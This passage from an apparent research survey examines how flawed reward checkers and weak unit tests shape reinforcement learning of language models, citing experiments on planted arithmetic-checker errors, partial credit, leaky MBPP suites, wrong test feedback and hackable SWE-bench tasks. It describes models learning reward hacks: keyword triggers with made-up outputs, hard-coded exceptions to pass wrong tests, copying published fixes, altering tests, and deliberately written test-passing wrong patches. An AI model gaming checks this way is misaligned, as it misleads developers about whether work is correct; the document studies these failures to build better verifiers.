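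A step would need to be right or wrong in a stable sense, the way a program either passes its tests or fails them. But the usefulness of opening a certain file at step 12 depends on what the agent does with the contents, so a check's error rates on that step change as the policy changes. A value of J that a developer measured before training may therefore become inaccurate during training.

J would also have to be positive in every kind of situation the agent meets. If the trainer credits each step separately, a check can do harm in some situations even when its average J is positive. Suppose J is 0.6 for edits, which make up a fifth of the steps, and −0.1 for searches, which make up the rest. The average is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = +0.04, but training with this check would make the agent worse at searching.

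The errors would average out only if they were drawn anew each time a check ran and the agent met similar situations often enough. Many step checks don't meet the first condition. A linter, for example, gives the same result every time it runs on the same code. The second condition is harder to meet than on MBPP, where the model returned to each problem about 33 times and wrote 16 programs each time. An agent that is 120 steps into a repair will rarely return to the same state, so errors can average out only across states that the model treats alike.

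Errors on early steps can also affect all later steps. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* starts from the observation that small errors in a learned step checker can build up to catastrophic failures when its scores guide a model's text generation. The paper studies generation after training, but an agent that sees a check's results as it works could face the same problem.

Random errors in a check should matter less on long tasks than on short ones when approvals are totaled over a whole rollout. Suppose two failed rollouts each have 200 steps, of which 110 are useful in one and 90 in the other, and a check approves 80% of useful steps and 20% of useless ones. The better rollout collects 106 approvals on average and the worse one 94. The difference of 12 has a standard deviation of 8, so the total ranks the two correctly about 93% of the time. With 20 steps each, 11 and 9 of them useful,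 the expected difference is 1.2 with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the ranking is right only about two times in three. This benefit doesn't extend to credit for single steps, and it depends on the errors being independent. If the agent in the worse rollout keeps repeating a useless command that the check always approves, its lead over the better one grows with the length of the rollout.

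## An arithmetic checker with planted, repeatable errors

A check that approves a useless command every time is making a systematic error, and experiments with random flips can't show what a model does once it finds one. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in an exact checker of decimal sums by adding rules that made it wrong whenever an answer had a particular feature. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI) with this checker.

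A typical problem is 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The model reasons in writing, puts its final answer in a box, and receives a reward of 1 or 0. Arithmetic is suitable because a program can compute every correct answer and generate unlimited new problems. The researchers therefore knew throughout training which verdicts were wrong. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 new problems with four rollouts each, so the training rollouts also gave an unbiased measurement of the model's performance. The task left plenty of room for improvement, with the reward rising from about 0.2 to about 0.9 under the exact checker.

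Egashira and colleagues tracked the true reward (what the exact checker would have given), the reward the model received, and the faulty checker's false-positive and false-negative rates. They classify the results by how the true reward changes during training. In a delay, it lags behind the reward from training with the exact checker but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, it rises and then stalls well below the level reached with the exact checker. In a collapse, it eventually falls, usually to a very low level.

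### What each planted error did

The table shows accuracy on 500 new sums after training. Before training, Qwen solved 20.6% and OLMo 16.2%.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
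| Rejects correct answers that lack this marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the right one | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of random errors as a delay. That fits Qwen, which lost at most 3.4 points. It fits OLMo less well, since random false negatives at a 50% rate left it 13.5 points behind when training stopped.

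Systematic false negatives also mostly caused delays, because the models learned to avoid whatever the checker rejected. In the most extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, so its false-negative rate began near 100%. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo kept to English but padded its answers with repeated words that made the language-detection program misidentify the language. Both then began to receive rewards for correct sums and improved. Such workarounds are possible only if the model can give a correct answer in a form the checker accepts. If the checker rejected every answer on a subject, the model would learn nothing about it from the checks.

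Accuracy plateaued when the checker accepted near misses. The right answer to the sum above is 79.637, so a 10% tolerance accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. By about step 50, the false-positive rate was close to 1, meaning nearly all the remaining wrong answers were close enough to pass. Almost every rollout then earned a reward of 1, which left almost no differences in reward for the training method, a variant of GRPO, to learn from. Accuracy did not collapse, because a model needs much the same skills to get a sum nearly right as to get it exactly right.

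The "Certainly" rule also led to a plateau, but the "python" rule led to a collapse. Qwen's plateaus may be due in good part to its output becoming less random. The untrained model already solved 53.3% of the sums at a lower sampling temperature, which makes it choose its most likely words more often.

A false positive does less harm if the model can't easily trigger it. When the checker accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range, the false-positive rate usually stayed below 0.3 and the only harm was slower training. The exception was a range around the length the model's answers tended towards anyway.

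### What the models learned from the two keywords

In both models, rewarding a keyword reinforced the whole style of answer that came with it. Under the "Certainly" rule, they opened with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. Under the "python" rule, they wrote Python-like code followed by a made-up output, such as −33.05 for the sum that equals 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues measure how well that style fits the task with a quantity they call conditional advantage. They take all rollouts that contain a trigger t, work out the advantage each would have had under the exact checker, and average these values:

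C(t) = (sum of the true advantages of rollouts containing t) / (number of rollouts containing t)

Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct, so the true advantages are +1.73 for a correct rollout and −0.58 for a wrong one. If "python" appears in three rollouts and all three are wrong, its conditional advantage is −0.58. If "Certainly" appears in one correct and one wrong rollout, its conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58)/2, or about +0.58. A word that appears in all eight rollouts has a conditional advantage of zero.

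To see whether this number predicts what happens, they trained OLMo 51 more times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Every phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's outputs. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
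| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to spread along with correct reasoning until the model earned full reward whether or not it was right, and training plateaued. When the conditional advantage was negative, the outcome depended on how common the phrase was. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" score almost the same, but "let me verify" did almost no harm, while "reason step by" destroyed the model's accuracy and left it repeating its instructions without answering.

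Initial frequency probably matters because the trigger competes with correct answers, which also earn a reward of 1. About 16% of OLMo's answers were correct at the start, so training reinforced "reason step by" nearly as often as correct answers, but "let me verify" only about a third as often. As correct answers become more common, a rarer phrase that usually accompanies wrong ones disappears. The evidence for this account is somewhat weak, because each phrase had a single run and a time limit cut 18 of the 51 runs short.

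The trigger also has to work reliably. When the checker accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit the word at all. A correct answer always receives a reward of 1, so once a model solves more than half of its sums, solving them earns more reward on average than using a trigger that works half the time.

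### Fewer errors and a worse result

The near-miss rule treats answers above and below the right one alike. Egashira and colleagues also tried halving the accepted range, so that the checker allowed near misses on one side only. This checker makes strictly fewer mistakes and has a lower false-positive rate at the start of training. But it did more harm, especially to OLMo, and could make training collapse where the two-sided rule only made it plateau.

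Their explanation is that a one-sided range pushes the model towards overestimating or underestimating. Suppose the right answer is 100 and the model's answers scatter by a few units around their average. If the checker accepts everything from 90 to 110, the model earns the most reward when its answers centre on 100. If the checker accepts only 100 to 110, the model earns the most when they centre on 105, so the reward favours a wrong answer.

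### What this does to J

All the false-positive rules in these experiments accept every correct answer, so J equals 1 minus the false-positive rate. One checker also accepts wrong answers that contain "Reason step by". That phrase appeared in 12.8% of OLMo's initial outputs, so the checker's J started at about 0.85 or higher, yet the true reward ended at 0.02. A checker that accepts half of all wrong answers at random has a J of 0.5, and OLMo reached 87.4% with it. A developer who chose between these two checkers by initial J would have picked the one that produced the much worse model.

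Random errors occur at the same rates however the model changes. With a systematic error, the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that have a certain feature, and training changes that share. Under the near-miss rule, J fell to nearly zero within about 50 steps. Under the rule against English, J started near zero and rose as the models found ways around the rule.

J also depends on the model being checked. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, never wrote "python" during training, so that rule did not harm it. The near-miss rule made the model collapse at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%, probably because it could already produce nearly correct answers when training began.

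### Whether changing error rates rescue the theory

Rad and colleagues, in whose theory the sign of J determines the direction of learning, anticipated part of this problem. They write that error rates may change during training and that their equation gives the direction of learning at each moment. They kept the rates fixed in their experiments and left changing rates to future work.

This reply accounts for the plateaus. The equation predicts that learning stops as J approaches zero, and it did. But learning stopped before the wrong answers had disappeared, so the errors changed the final result as well as the speed of learning. The practical advice to measure J early in training doesn't help much, because the early value doesn't show how J will change later.

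The reply doesn't hold for the collapses. A checker that accepts every correct answer can't have a negative J, however much its false-positive rate changes. When J is zero or above, the equation predicts that the share of wrong answers won't grow. But under the "python" rule, Qwen's share of wrong answers grew from about 79% to 99.4%.

The theory fails because it assumes that the checker accepts all wrong answers at the same rate. Under the "python" rule, the checker accepts every wrong answer that contains the word "python" and rejects all other wrong answers. Correct answers still earn more than wrong ones on average, so J is positive. But a wrong answer containing the word earns the same reward as a correct one, so the reward does not prevent the model from shifting from correct answers to wrong ones that contain it.

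*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when this happens for any checker that accepts all correct answers. With such a checker, accuracy equals the share of answers it accepts times the share of those that are correct. If acceptance rises from 60% to 90% while the correct share of accepted answers falls from 50% to 20%, accuracy drops from 30% to 18%. J falls from 0.57 to 0.12 but never becomes negative.

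They produced the same effect in Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace the digits of a number according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the checker would accept and 40% wrong answers that it would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

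Their simulations also suggest why a trigger's initial frequency matters. Accuracy improved when 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, improved and then declined when 30% were wrong, and declined from the beginning when 50% were wrong.

A trigger that works on every problem has another advantage, because the model can reuse one habit, such as writing "python", for every sum but has to learn a different correct answer for each. A theory that treats each problem separately misses this effect. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, isolated it in a model of about 100,000 parameters that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. Their checker always accepted one wrong answer per problem, so its false-positive rate stayed fixed while they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Final accuracy was 97.4% when each problem had its own wrong answer and 84.0%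 when all 64 shared one, although results in the shared case varied widely between runs. Sharing no longer affected accuracy when they gave each problem a separate copy of the model.

Li and colleagues then compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors from a checker. Removing the shared wrong answer left the model 8 points more accurate than removing the scattered errors, and 38 points more accurate at a higher learning rate. The model was so small that the exact figures mean little for language models, but the comparison shows that the number of errors can be a poor guide to which ones to fix.

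### Predicting the damage before training

Egashira and colleagues conclude that the effect of a faulty checker is hard to predict. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, had some success predicting it with an audit. To explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request, their models, with about 4 billion parameters, named the features of the request that mattered. A program can compute exactly which features matter. Before training, the researchers gave each faulty checker pairs of explanations and counted how often it scored the worse one higher, with ties counting as half. They also recorded whether its scores were too high or too low on average.

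One checker tested only whether the features an explanation named were enough to determine the decision, so it didn't penalize irrelevant ones. It chose the worse explanation 21% of the time and scored too generously. The model trained against it learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when three were enough. The model's true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, while the score from the checker reached 0.940. A language-model judge that chose wrongly 9% of the time and scored slightly too low did no measurable harm.

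The audit, combined with a short trial run measuring how often all rewards in a group were identical, predicted what kind of failure each checker would cause, but didn't reliably predict how large the damage would be. The damage from the checker that encouraged padding was about 0.22 in the original experiments and between 0.02 and 0.10 when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated them with different software and models.

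The audit also worked partly because the test pairs included padded explanations. An auditor of the arithmetic checker who hadn't thought of "python" would have had no pair that exposed that trigger. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, which would reveal an exploited trigger only after the policy had learned it.

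### How far the evidence reaches

The main experiments use small models, but a shorter run with OLMo3-32B gave the same pattern of delays, plateaus and collapse. The more serious limit is probably that all the experiments use one short task and errors that the experimenters chose, including keywords that a model can produce at will. Natural errors may be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that training did not amplify the false positives of real but weak test suites for code.

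Real checkers can also have several flaws at once, and the flaws' effects don't just add up. Egashira and colleagues combined the rule against English with the reward for "Certainly". Qwen switched to Chinese, which kept it from using the English keyword, and its training only slowed. OLMo collapsed completely, although it hadn't under either rule alone.

These experiments differ from long agent tasks mainly in that the faulty checker supplied the entire reward, while an agent usually also has an outcome reward, which may be more accurate. The closest experiment alternated the faulty checker with the exact one. With the exact checker on one training step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. After that,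 the faulty checker accepted everything they wrote, so they learned only from the steps with the exact checker. Adding a faulty check's score to an outcome reward within the same rollout could work differently, but the experiments did not cover this.

Long rollouts could also make rare triggers common. If an agent has a 1% chance of producing a feature at each step, the feature appears at least once in 87% of 200-step rollouts. A check that rewards any rollout containing that feature would then have a very high false-positive rate from the start.

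## Small programming problems scored by weak unit tests

Egashira and colleagues chose which errors their checker made. The test suites that developers actually train on also have errors, because a few tests can't cover everything a program should do. These errors are systematic, unlike the random flips that Plesner and colleagues applied to MBPP results, since a suite with a gap accepts the same wrong program every time. Small programming problems are useful for studying these gaps because a computer can quickly run both a weak suite and a thorough one on the same program.

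### Two meanings of "partial tests"

"Partial tests" can mean an incomplete suite, which checks only some of the requirements. Such a suite produces false positives even when the reward is all-or-nothing. The term can also mean partial credit, a reward equal to the fraction of tests that a program passes. This changes how training ranks failed programs, even when the suite is complete.

Suppose a program must decide whether any two numbers in a list add up to a target, and a complete suite has ten tests. Eight use short lists and two use lists of a million numbers. Program A compares every pair, so it passes the eight short tests and runs out of time on the other two. Program B uses a fast method, but a bug makes it skip the last number in the list, so it fails the seven tests in which that number matters. Partial credit gives A 0.8 and B 0.3, even though B needs only a one-line change and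 A needs a different algorithm.

If both are in a GRPO group with six other failed programs that pass five tests each, the mean reward is 0.51 and the standard deviation is 0.127. A then gets an advantage of +2.27 and B gets −1.68, so training moves the model towards the slow method, which handles only easy cases. With an all-or-nothing reward, all eight programs would get zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

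Now suppose B's only fault is that it crashes on an empty list, which one test covers. B then scores 0.9, and its advantage becomes +2.03, compared with +1.38 for A. Partial credit breaks the tie among the eight failures in favour of the best one, although it still reinforces A. Whether it helps overall depends on how often programs that pass more tests are also closer to being correct.

### Partial credit in training

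Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) at the French company Mistral tried partial credit on competition problems and dropped it. In *Magistral*, they trained a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 steps with partial credit and, separately, for 250 steps without it. With partial credit, the trainer discarded only a third as much data because of identical rewards, but the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition problems.

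Li, Liu and colleagues made the comparison more systematically in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026). They trained three models for 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 programs per problem, and changed only the reward. For one model they also replaced GRPO with RLOO, a similar method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the percentage of 403 test problems that the models solved in one attempt and at least once in 16 attempts.

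| Model and method | One attempt, all-or-nothing | One attempt, partial credit | 16 attempts, all-or-nothing | 16 attempts, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

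In the first comparison, partial credit was clearly ahead early in training, but the lead disappeared. The model learned to solve nearly the same training problems with either reward, and outcomes differed on only 97 of 3,521. With 16 attempts, partial credit was about 2 points behind in all four comparisons, so it may have narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

Among groups with any difference in reward, 77.5% contained at least three distinct scores, so a shortage of information doesn't explain this. Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which every program in a group had failed, applied one small update based on partial credit, and measured whether a known correct program became more likely. Its probability barely rose. Adding a correct program to the group had a much larger effect, although the comparison favors adding a correct program because the one they added was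 a rewritten version of the one whose probability they measured.

The updates were weak because failed programs in the same group pulled the model in opposite directions. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, sorted the failures into programs that needed only a small repair and programs with the wrong approach. Both kinds occurred on 318 of the 392 problems. On 36.5% of those, the best-scoring program with the wrong approach passed more tests than the best-scoring repairable one. In one case, a brute-force solution passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, as program A did in the example above.

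Simple fixes to the reward didn't change the result much. Giving harder tests more weight left the first model at 40.4% with one attempt and 55.3% with 16. Switching from partial credit to the all-or-nothing reward after the first third of training gave 40.6% and 57.8%, about the same as using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

Partial credit can also go wrong when the model revises its program over several turns. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in preliminary runs for *COBALT* that their models learned to keep producing partly correct programs. They switched to a stepped reward of 1 for passing every test, 0.2 for passing at least half, 0 for passing some but less than half, and −0.1 for passing none, plus small bonuses for improvement and format. *Beyond Binary* (2026) reports that using only partial credit for each turn did worse than ordinary GRPO with only an outcome reward,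 especially on harder problems. Adding a reward for the outcome of the whole attempt improved the results.

### Partial credit on whole repositories

*CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested partial credit on long tasks by training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to repair software repositories, with up to 122,880 tokens of output per rollout. When the reward was the plain fraction of tests passed, the model's performance collapsed early in training.

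In a repository, most tests protect existing behaviour and pass before the agent does anything. If seven of ten tests are of this kind and three check a new feature, an agent that changes nothing scores 0.7, while one that builds the feature but breaks a function covered by five of the old tests scores 0.5. In the actual runs, the reward was teaching the agent not to change the code. The average penalty for breaking something was 3.71 times the average reward for progress, and 58.3% of the positive advantages went to patches (sets of code changes) that left the pass rate unchanged.

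CodeLift corrects the weights by looking at which tests pass and fail together. It puts tests with identical results across the rollouts into one test group, and patches with identical results into one patch group. It then sets

weight of a test group = (share of patch groups that fail it) / (sum of these shares over all test groups)

If the two patches above are the only ones, the two old tests that both patches pass get no weight. The five broken tests form one test group and the three new tests form another. One of the two patch groups fails each test group, so each test group has a weight of 0.5. Both patches now score 0.5, so doing nothing no longer scores higher. In training, this weighting reduced the ratio of penalty to reward from 3.71 to 1.08.

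CodeLift also includes an intermediate check. Whenever the agent runs its own tests, the trainer saves the current code and later scores it with the hidden tests. If the saved version scores higher than the final one, the steps that led to it get the difference as extra credit. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt on two benchmarks of real repository tasks, SWE-bench Verified and the Python part of the harder SWE-bench Pro.

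| Reward | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 34.6 | 16.5 |
| Partial credit, old and new tests balanced | 34.5 | 16.9 |
| CodeLift weights | 35.8 | 19.9 |
| CodeLift weights and credit for saved versions | 38.3 | 20.2 |

Each method used a single training seed, so differences of about a point mean little. The full method's lead of almost 4 points on both benchmarks is better evidence that partial credit can help long tasks when it is weighted correctly. All-or-nothing rewards gave a learning signal in 47.9% of the rollout groups, compared with 75.1% for CodeLift, so there was more to gain from ranking failures. Balancing old and new tests prevented the collapse but did not beat the all-or-nothing reward.

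### Three tests or a hundred

Another question is whether a model trained with an incomplete suite learns to write the wrong programs that the suite accepts. Chuyifei Zhang tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a preregistered experiment with the main hypotheses and analyses fixed before data collection.

MBPP has about three tests per problem. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated ones. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP problems with GRPO, in groups of eight and without a KL penalty. Five runs used the original tests as the reward, and five used only the extra tests. Both rewards were all-or-nothing. Each run lasted 400 steps, and the two sets of runs had matching seeds and were otherwise identical. Zhang then scored all the models with the extra tests on 292 other problems, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+, a similar benchmark.

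The models trained on the extra tests ended only 0.20 percentage points ahead. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.74, and the one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.75, half the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. If anything, the scoring should have favoured those models, since it used the same kind of tests they had trained on.

This bound is less reassuring because the models improved so little. Training raised scores by 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and by 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the total improvement. The experiment rules out a large absolute loss, but it can't show that weak tests didn't harm learning.

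### What the weak tests rewarded

The original tests did reward wrong code. Throughout training, about 15% of the programs they accepted failed the extra tests, and models trained on the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward than the others. Zhang applied written rules to all 2,821 of these false positives in the Qwen runs and classified 47.6% as truly wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). This analysis was exploratory, and the share fell from 68.8% to 59.9% and then 47.6% as Zhang refined the rules to excuse more programs.

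Many of the rest failed because the extra tests were faulty. In one problem, the program must find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a text. The reference program that generated the expected answers has a bug, so 48 of the 102 extra tests have a wrong answer. For "Aaa", the expected answer is 0, but the correct answer is 1. A correct solution to this problem could never earn a reward from the extra tests. Other false positives came from tests with invalid inputs, vague problem descriptions, or programs that were correct but slow. The experiment therefore compared two imperfect test suites, and errors in the extra tests may have hidden part of the benefit of their thoroughness.

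The 48% figure also makes the problem look larger than it is. If 15% of the accepted programs were false positives and about half of those were truly wrong, only about 7% of the rewards went to bad code. Correct programs usually received the same reward. If a group has three correct programs, one false positive and four rejected programs, each of the four accepted ones gets an advantage of +1, so GRPO reinforces the false positive only as strongly as each correct program. The danger is in groups where every accepted program is wrong, because all the positive reinforcement then goes to bad code. These made up 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program.

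Even so, false positives barely increased during training, from 14.5% of accepted programs in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last, a change well within chance. Zhang also sampled programs from untrained models on 11 problems with persistent false positives. On nine of them, the untrained models already made the mistakes that the weak tests accepted, and the typical wrong output was at least as common among their accepted programs as it was after training.

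The wrong programs also had little in common. On the problem with the most persistent false positives, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, and a search found no signs of deliberate tricks such as hard-coded answers. Misreading a requirement in one MBPP problem doesn't help on the next, whereas the keywords in the arithmetic experiments worked on every problem. This difference probably explains part of why Zhang's result differs from the collapses that Egashira and colleagues produced, although neither experiment isolates its effect.

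### A cheap audit before training

Because the mistakes were there from the start, Zhang could predict where false positives would occur. The audit draws 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and runs both test suites on them. A problem's leakiness is the share of programs that fail the extra tests among those that pass the original ones. If ten of the 16 pass the original tests and four of those ten fail the extra tests, the leakiness is 0.4.

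Across 216 problems, leakiness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewards that later went to false positives. Accounting for problem difficulty barely changed this. On the 77 training problems that the audit flagged, 45.9% of accepted programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the test suites of 18 problems would have removed about half of the false positives.

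Zhang repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Llama 3.2 1B, after fixing the criteria for success in advance.

| Result | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Llama 3.2 1B | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between audit and later false positives | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 | Preregistered |
| Extra false positives on flagged training problems | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points | Preregistered |
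| Share of false positives that were truly wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% | Exploratory |
| Lead from training on extra tests, flagged held-out problems | 1.6 points | −1.4 points | Positive but unclear | Exploratory |

In the last row, weak tests seemed to lower Qwen's performance on held-out problems of the flagged kind, but the effect was reversed for DeepSeek-Coder. The audit shows where a suite will reward wrong code, but it is little help in predicting how much worse the model will become.

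The audit also misses some weak tests. When the untrained model rarely solves a problem, few of its 16 programs pass the original tests, so a leakiness of zero may be based on a single program. Later training rollouts exposed weaknesses in 74 problems that the audit had passed as clean. The audit also needs a better suite to compare against, and a developer who already has one could train on it instead. The audit is therefore most useful when the better suite is too slow to run on every rollout, or when someone has yet to write it and needs to know which problems to start with.

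### Why small models and short tasks limit the result

Zhang limits the conclusions to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, 400 steps and short functions. Each of these limits reduces the opportunity to exploit a weak test. A larger model may learn patterns in what the tests leave out. It may also improve more from training, so it would have more improvement to lose.

The runs also gave repeated errors little chance to build up. The rollout totals imply that each step used only two problems, so a 400-step run visited each of the 250 problems about three times. In a preregistered follow-up, Zhang doubled the number of steps for DeepSeek-Coder and Llama, with three seeds each, and again found no growth in the groups whose accepted programs were all wrong. The DeepSeek-Coder runs were precise enough for this result to be informative, but the Llama runs had about a 63% chance of missing a four-point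 rise. Even the longer runs visited each problem only about six times.

Task length may be the most serious limit on applying the MBPP result to agents. An MBPP solution is a single short function with a few requirements, so three tests can cover much of what matters. A change to a repository has many more requirements, and the agent can edit files and look for the tests. Zhang cites *SpecBench* (Zhao et al., 2026), which found that the gap between passing tests and meeting the specification grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. Test suites for large repositories also accept wrong patches, and the MBPP result does not show that training would be equally unaffected by those errors.

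### Wrong test results as feedback

So far, the test results determined the reward. Models also read test results when they revise their code, and a wrong result can lead a model to break a correct program. Chen and colleagues studied this on 184 competition problems. They made two visible tests wrong by swapping their expected outputs and left the other tests unchanged. After each attempt, the model saw one visible test that its program had failed, and it could revise the program up to eight times. Correct hidden tests determined the final score.

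Every model tested got worse. GPT-5 solved 82.4% of the problems before any feedback and 71.4% after one round. It later recovered to 78.1%, but its score rose and fell as it fitted its code to whichever test it had seen last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68.9% to 51.2%, although it improved steadily when all the tests were correct.

The changes took three forms. A few were hard-coded exceptions, such as the special case for 0 that one model added when told that 0 should count as a prime number. Others were rules that looked general but served only to pass the wrong test. In most models, the most common change was to make the program solve a different problem. In one puzzle, a shopper can steal items while the cashier is busy, and the correct program made the shopper pay for everything when the cashier took no time. After a wrong test gave the answer as zero, the model removed that rule and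 let the shopper leave without paying.

Training on correct feedback appeared to make this worse. COBALT collects attempts of up to three turns from a fixed model, cuts them off after each turn, and trains a model to write the next program. For Qwen3 8B, the number of changes that fitted a wrong test rose from 229 to 855 after this training. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because the count includes only programs that also pass all the correct visible tests, and a more capable model produces more of those. But wrong feedback also lowered the trained model's score by 5.5 points over eight rounds, compared with 4.0 before training. The feedback in training was always correct, so the model was never trained to disregard wrong feedback.

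Chen and colleagues' remedy was to include wrong feedback in training while keeping the reward accurate. They reran the last program in each stored attempt against swapped tests and replaced the real result with the wrong one, so a model didn't have to generate any new text. The hidden tests still determined the reward, so changing correct code to fit a wrong test now lowered it. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when two visible tests were wrong.

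| Model | Before feedback | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B with COBALT | 47.0 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3 8B with COBALT and wrong feedback in training | 47.7 | 50.5 |
| R1-Distill 8B with COBALT | 40.3 | 35.3 |
| R1-Distill 8B with COBALT and wrong feedback in training | 42.5 | 40.3 |

The number of changes that fitted a wrong test fell from 855 to 85 for Qwen, but only from 196 to 119 for R1-Distill, which still got worse in later rounds. Chen and colleagues warn that the remedy can make a model too reluctant to accept correct feedback, since Qwen's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 38.0% to 37.4%. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because R1-Distill improved on the same benchmark and both models improved on the ordinary version of the problems they were tested on.

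The remedy requires hidden tests that are more reliable than the visible ones. If the same wrong tests had supplied both the feedback and the reward, training would have reinforced fitting the code to them. The models also had little information, because they saw one failing test per round and could not run anything themselves. A repair agent can read the test's code and try other inputs before deciding whether the program or the test is wrong, but these experiments don't show whether it would learn to do so.

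## Software repair agents scored by a repository's tests

An agent that repairs real software works on a whole repository instead of a single function, but its reward usually still depends on whether a set of tests passes at the end.

### From a merged change to a training task

Most repair tasks come from bugs that programmers have already fixed. A programmer submits a fix as a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the project, and usually links it to an issue that describes the bug. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, describes how it turns pull requests into tasks. The team separates each pull request into the reference fix and the new tests, then returns the repository to its state before the fix. The agent gets the issue and the broken code. The team keeps a task only if the tests fail on the broken code and pass with the reference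 fix.

This requirement shows that the tests can tell the broken code from the reference fix, but not whether they handle other patches correctly. Suppose an export function crashes whenever a column name contains an accented letter, and the programmer who fixes it adds one test with the name "café". A patch that only replaces "é" with "e" would pass, even though the function would still crash on other accented letters. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that such gaps are common because programmers write these tests with the fix already in hand, to keep the bug from coming back rather than to reject other people's wrong fixes.

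The tests can also check for details the issue doesn't specify, such as the exact wording of an error message, and so reject correct work. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions.

An agent can also pass without working out a repair. It may find the published fix in its environment or on the internet, or it may alter the tests or the program that runs them. A copied fix can be correct, so testing the final code won't reveal the copying. Rewarding the copy is still a mistake, because it teaches the agent to search for answers, which won't help with a bug that nobody has fixed.

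### How many test suites accept a wrong fix

For 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Rajan asked a model to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. The model saw the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix. For each passing patch that wasn't a copy of the reference fix, a script ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and compared the results with those of the reference fix. Rajan counted a task as hackable if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix.

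| Attacking model | Hackable tasks | Difference on an input that the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs. The tests were the same in every row, so the number of wrong patches a suite accepts depends on which model writes the patches. A developer who audits a suite with a weak model will underestimate how many wrong patches a stronger policy could get past it.

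The last row is closest to training, where the policy doesn't see the reference fix. Without seeing that fix, Sonnet 5.5 often failed to write a wrong patch, and 31% of its passing "exploits" turned out to be the reference fix. When a bug is small, the shortest passing patch may be the right one.

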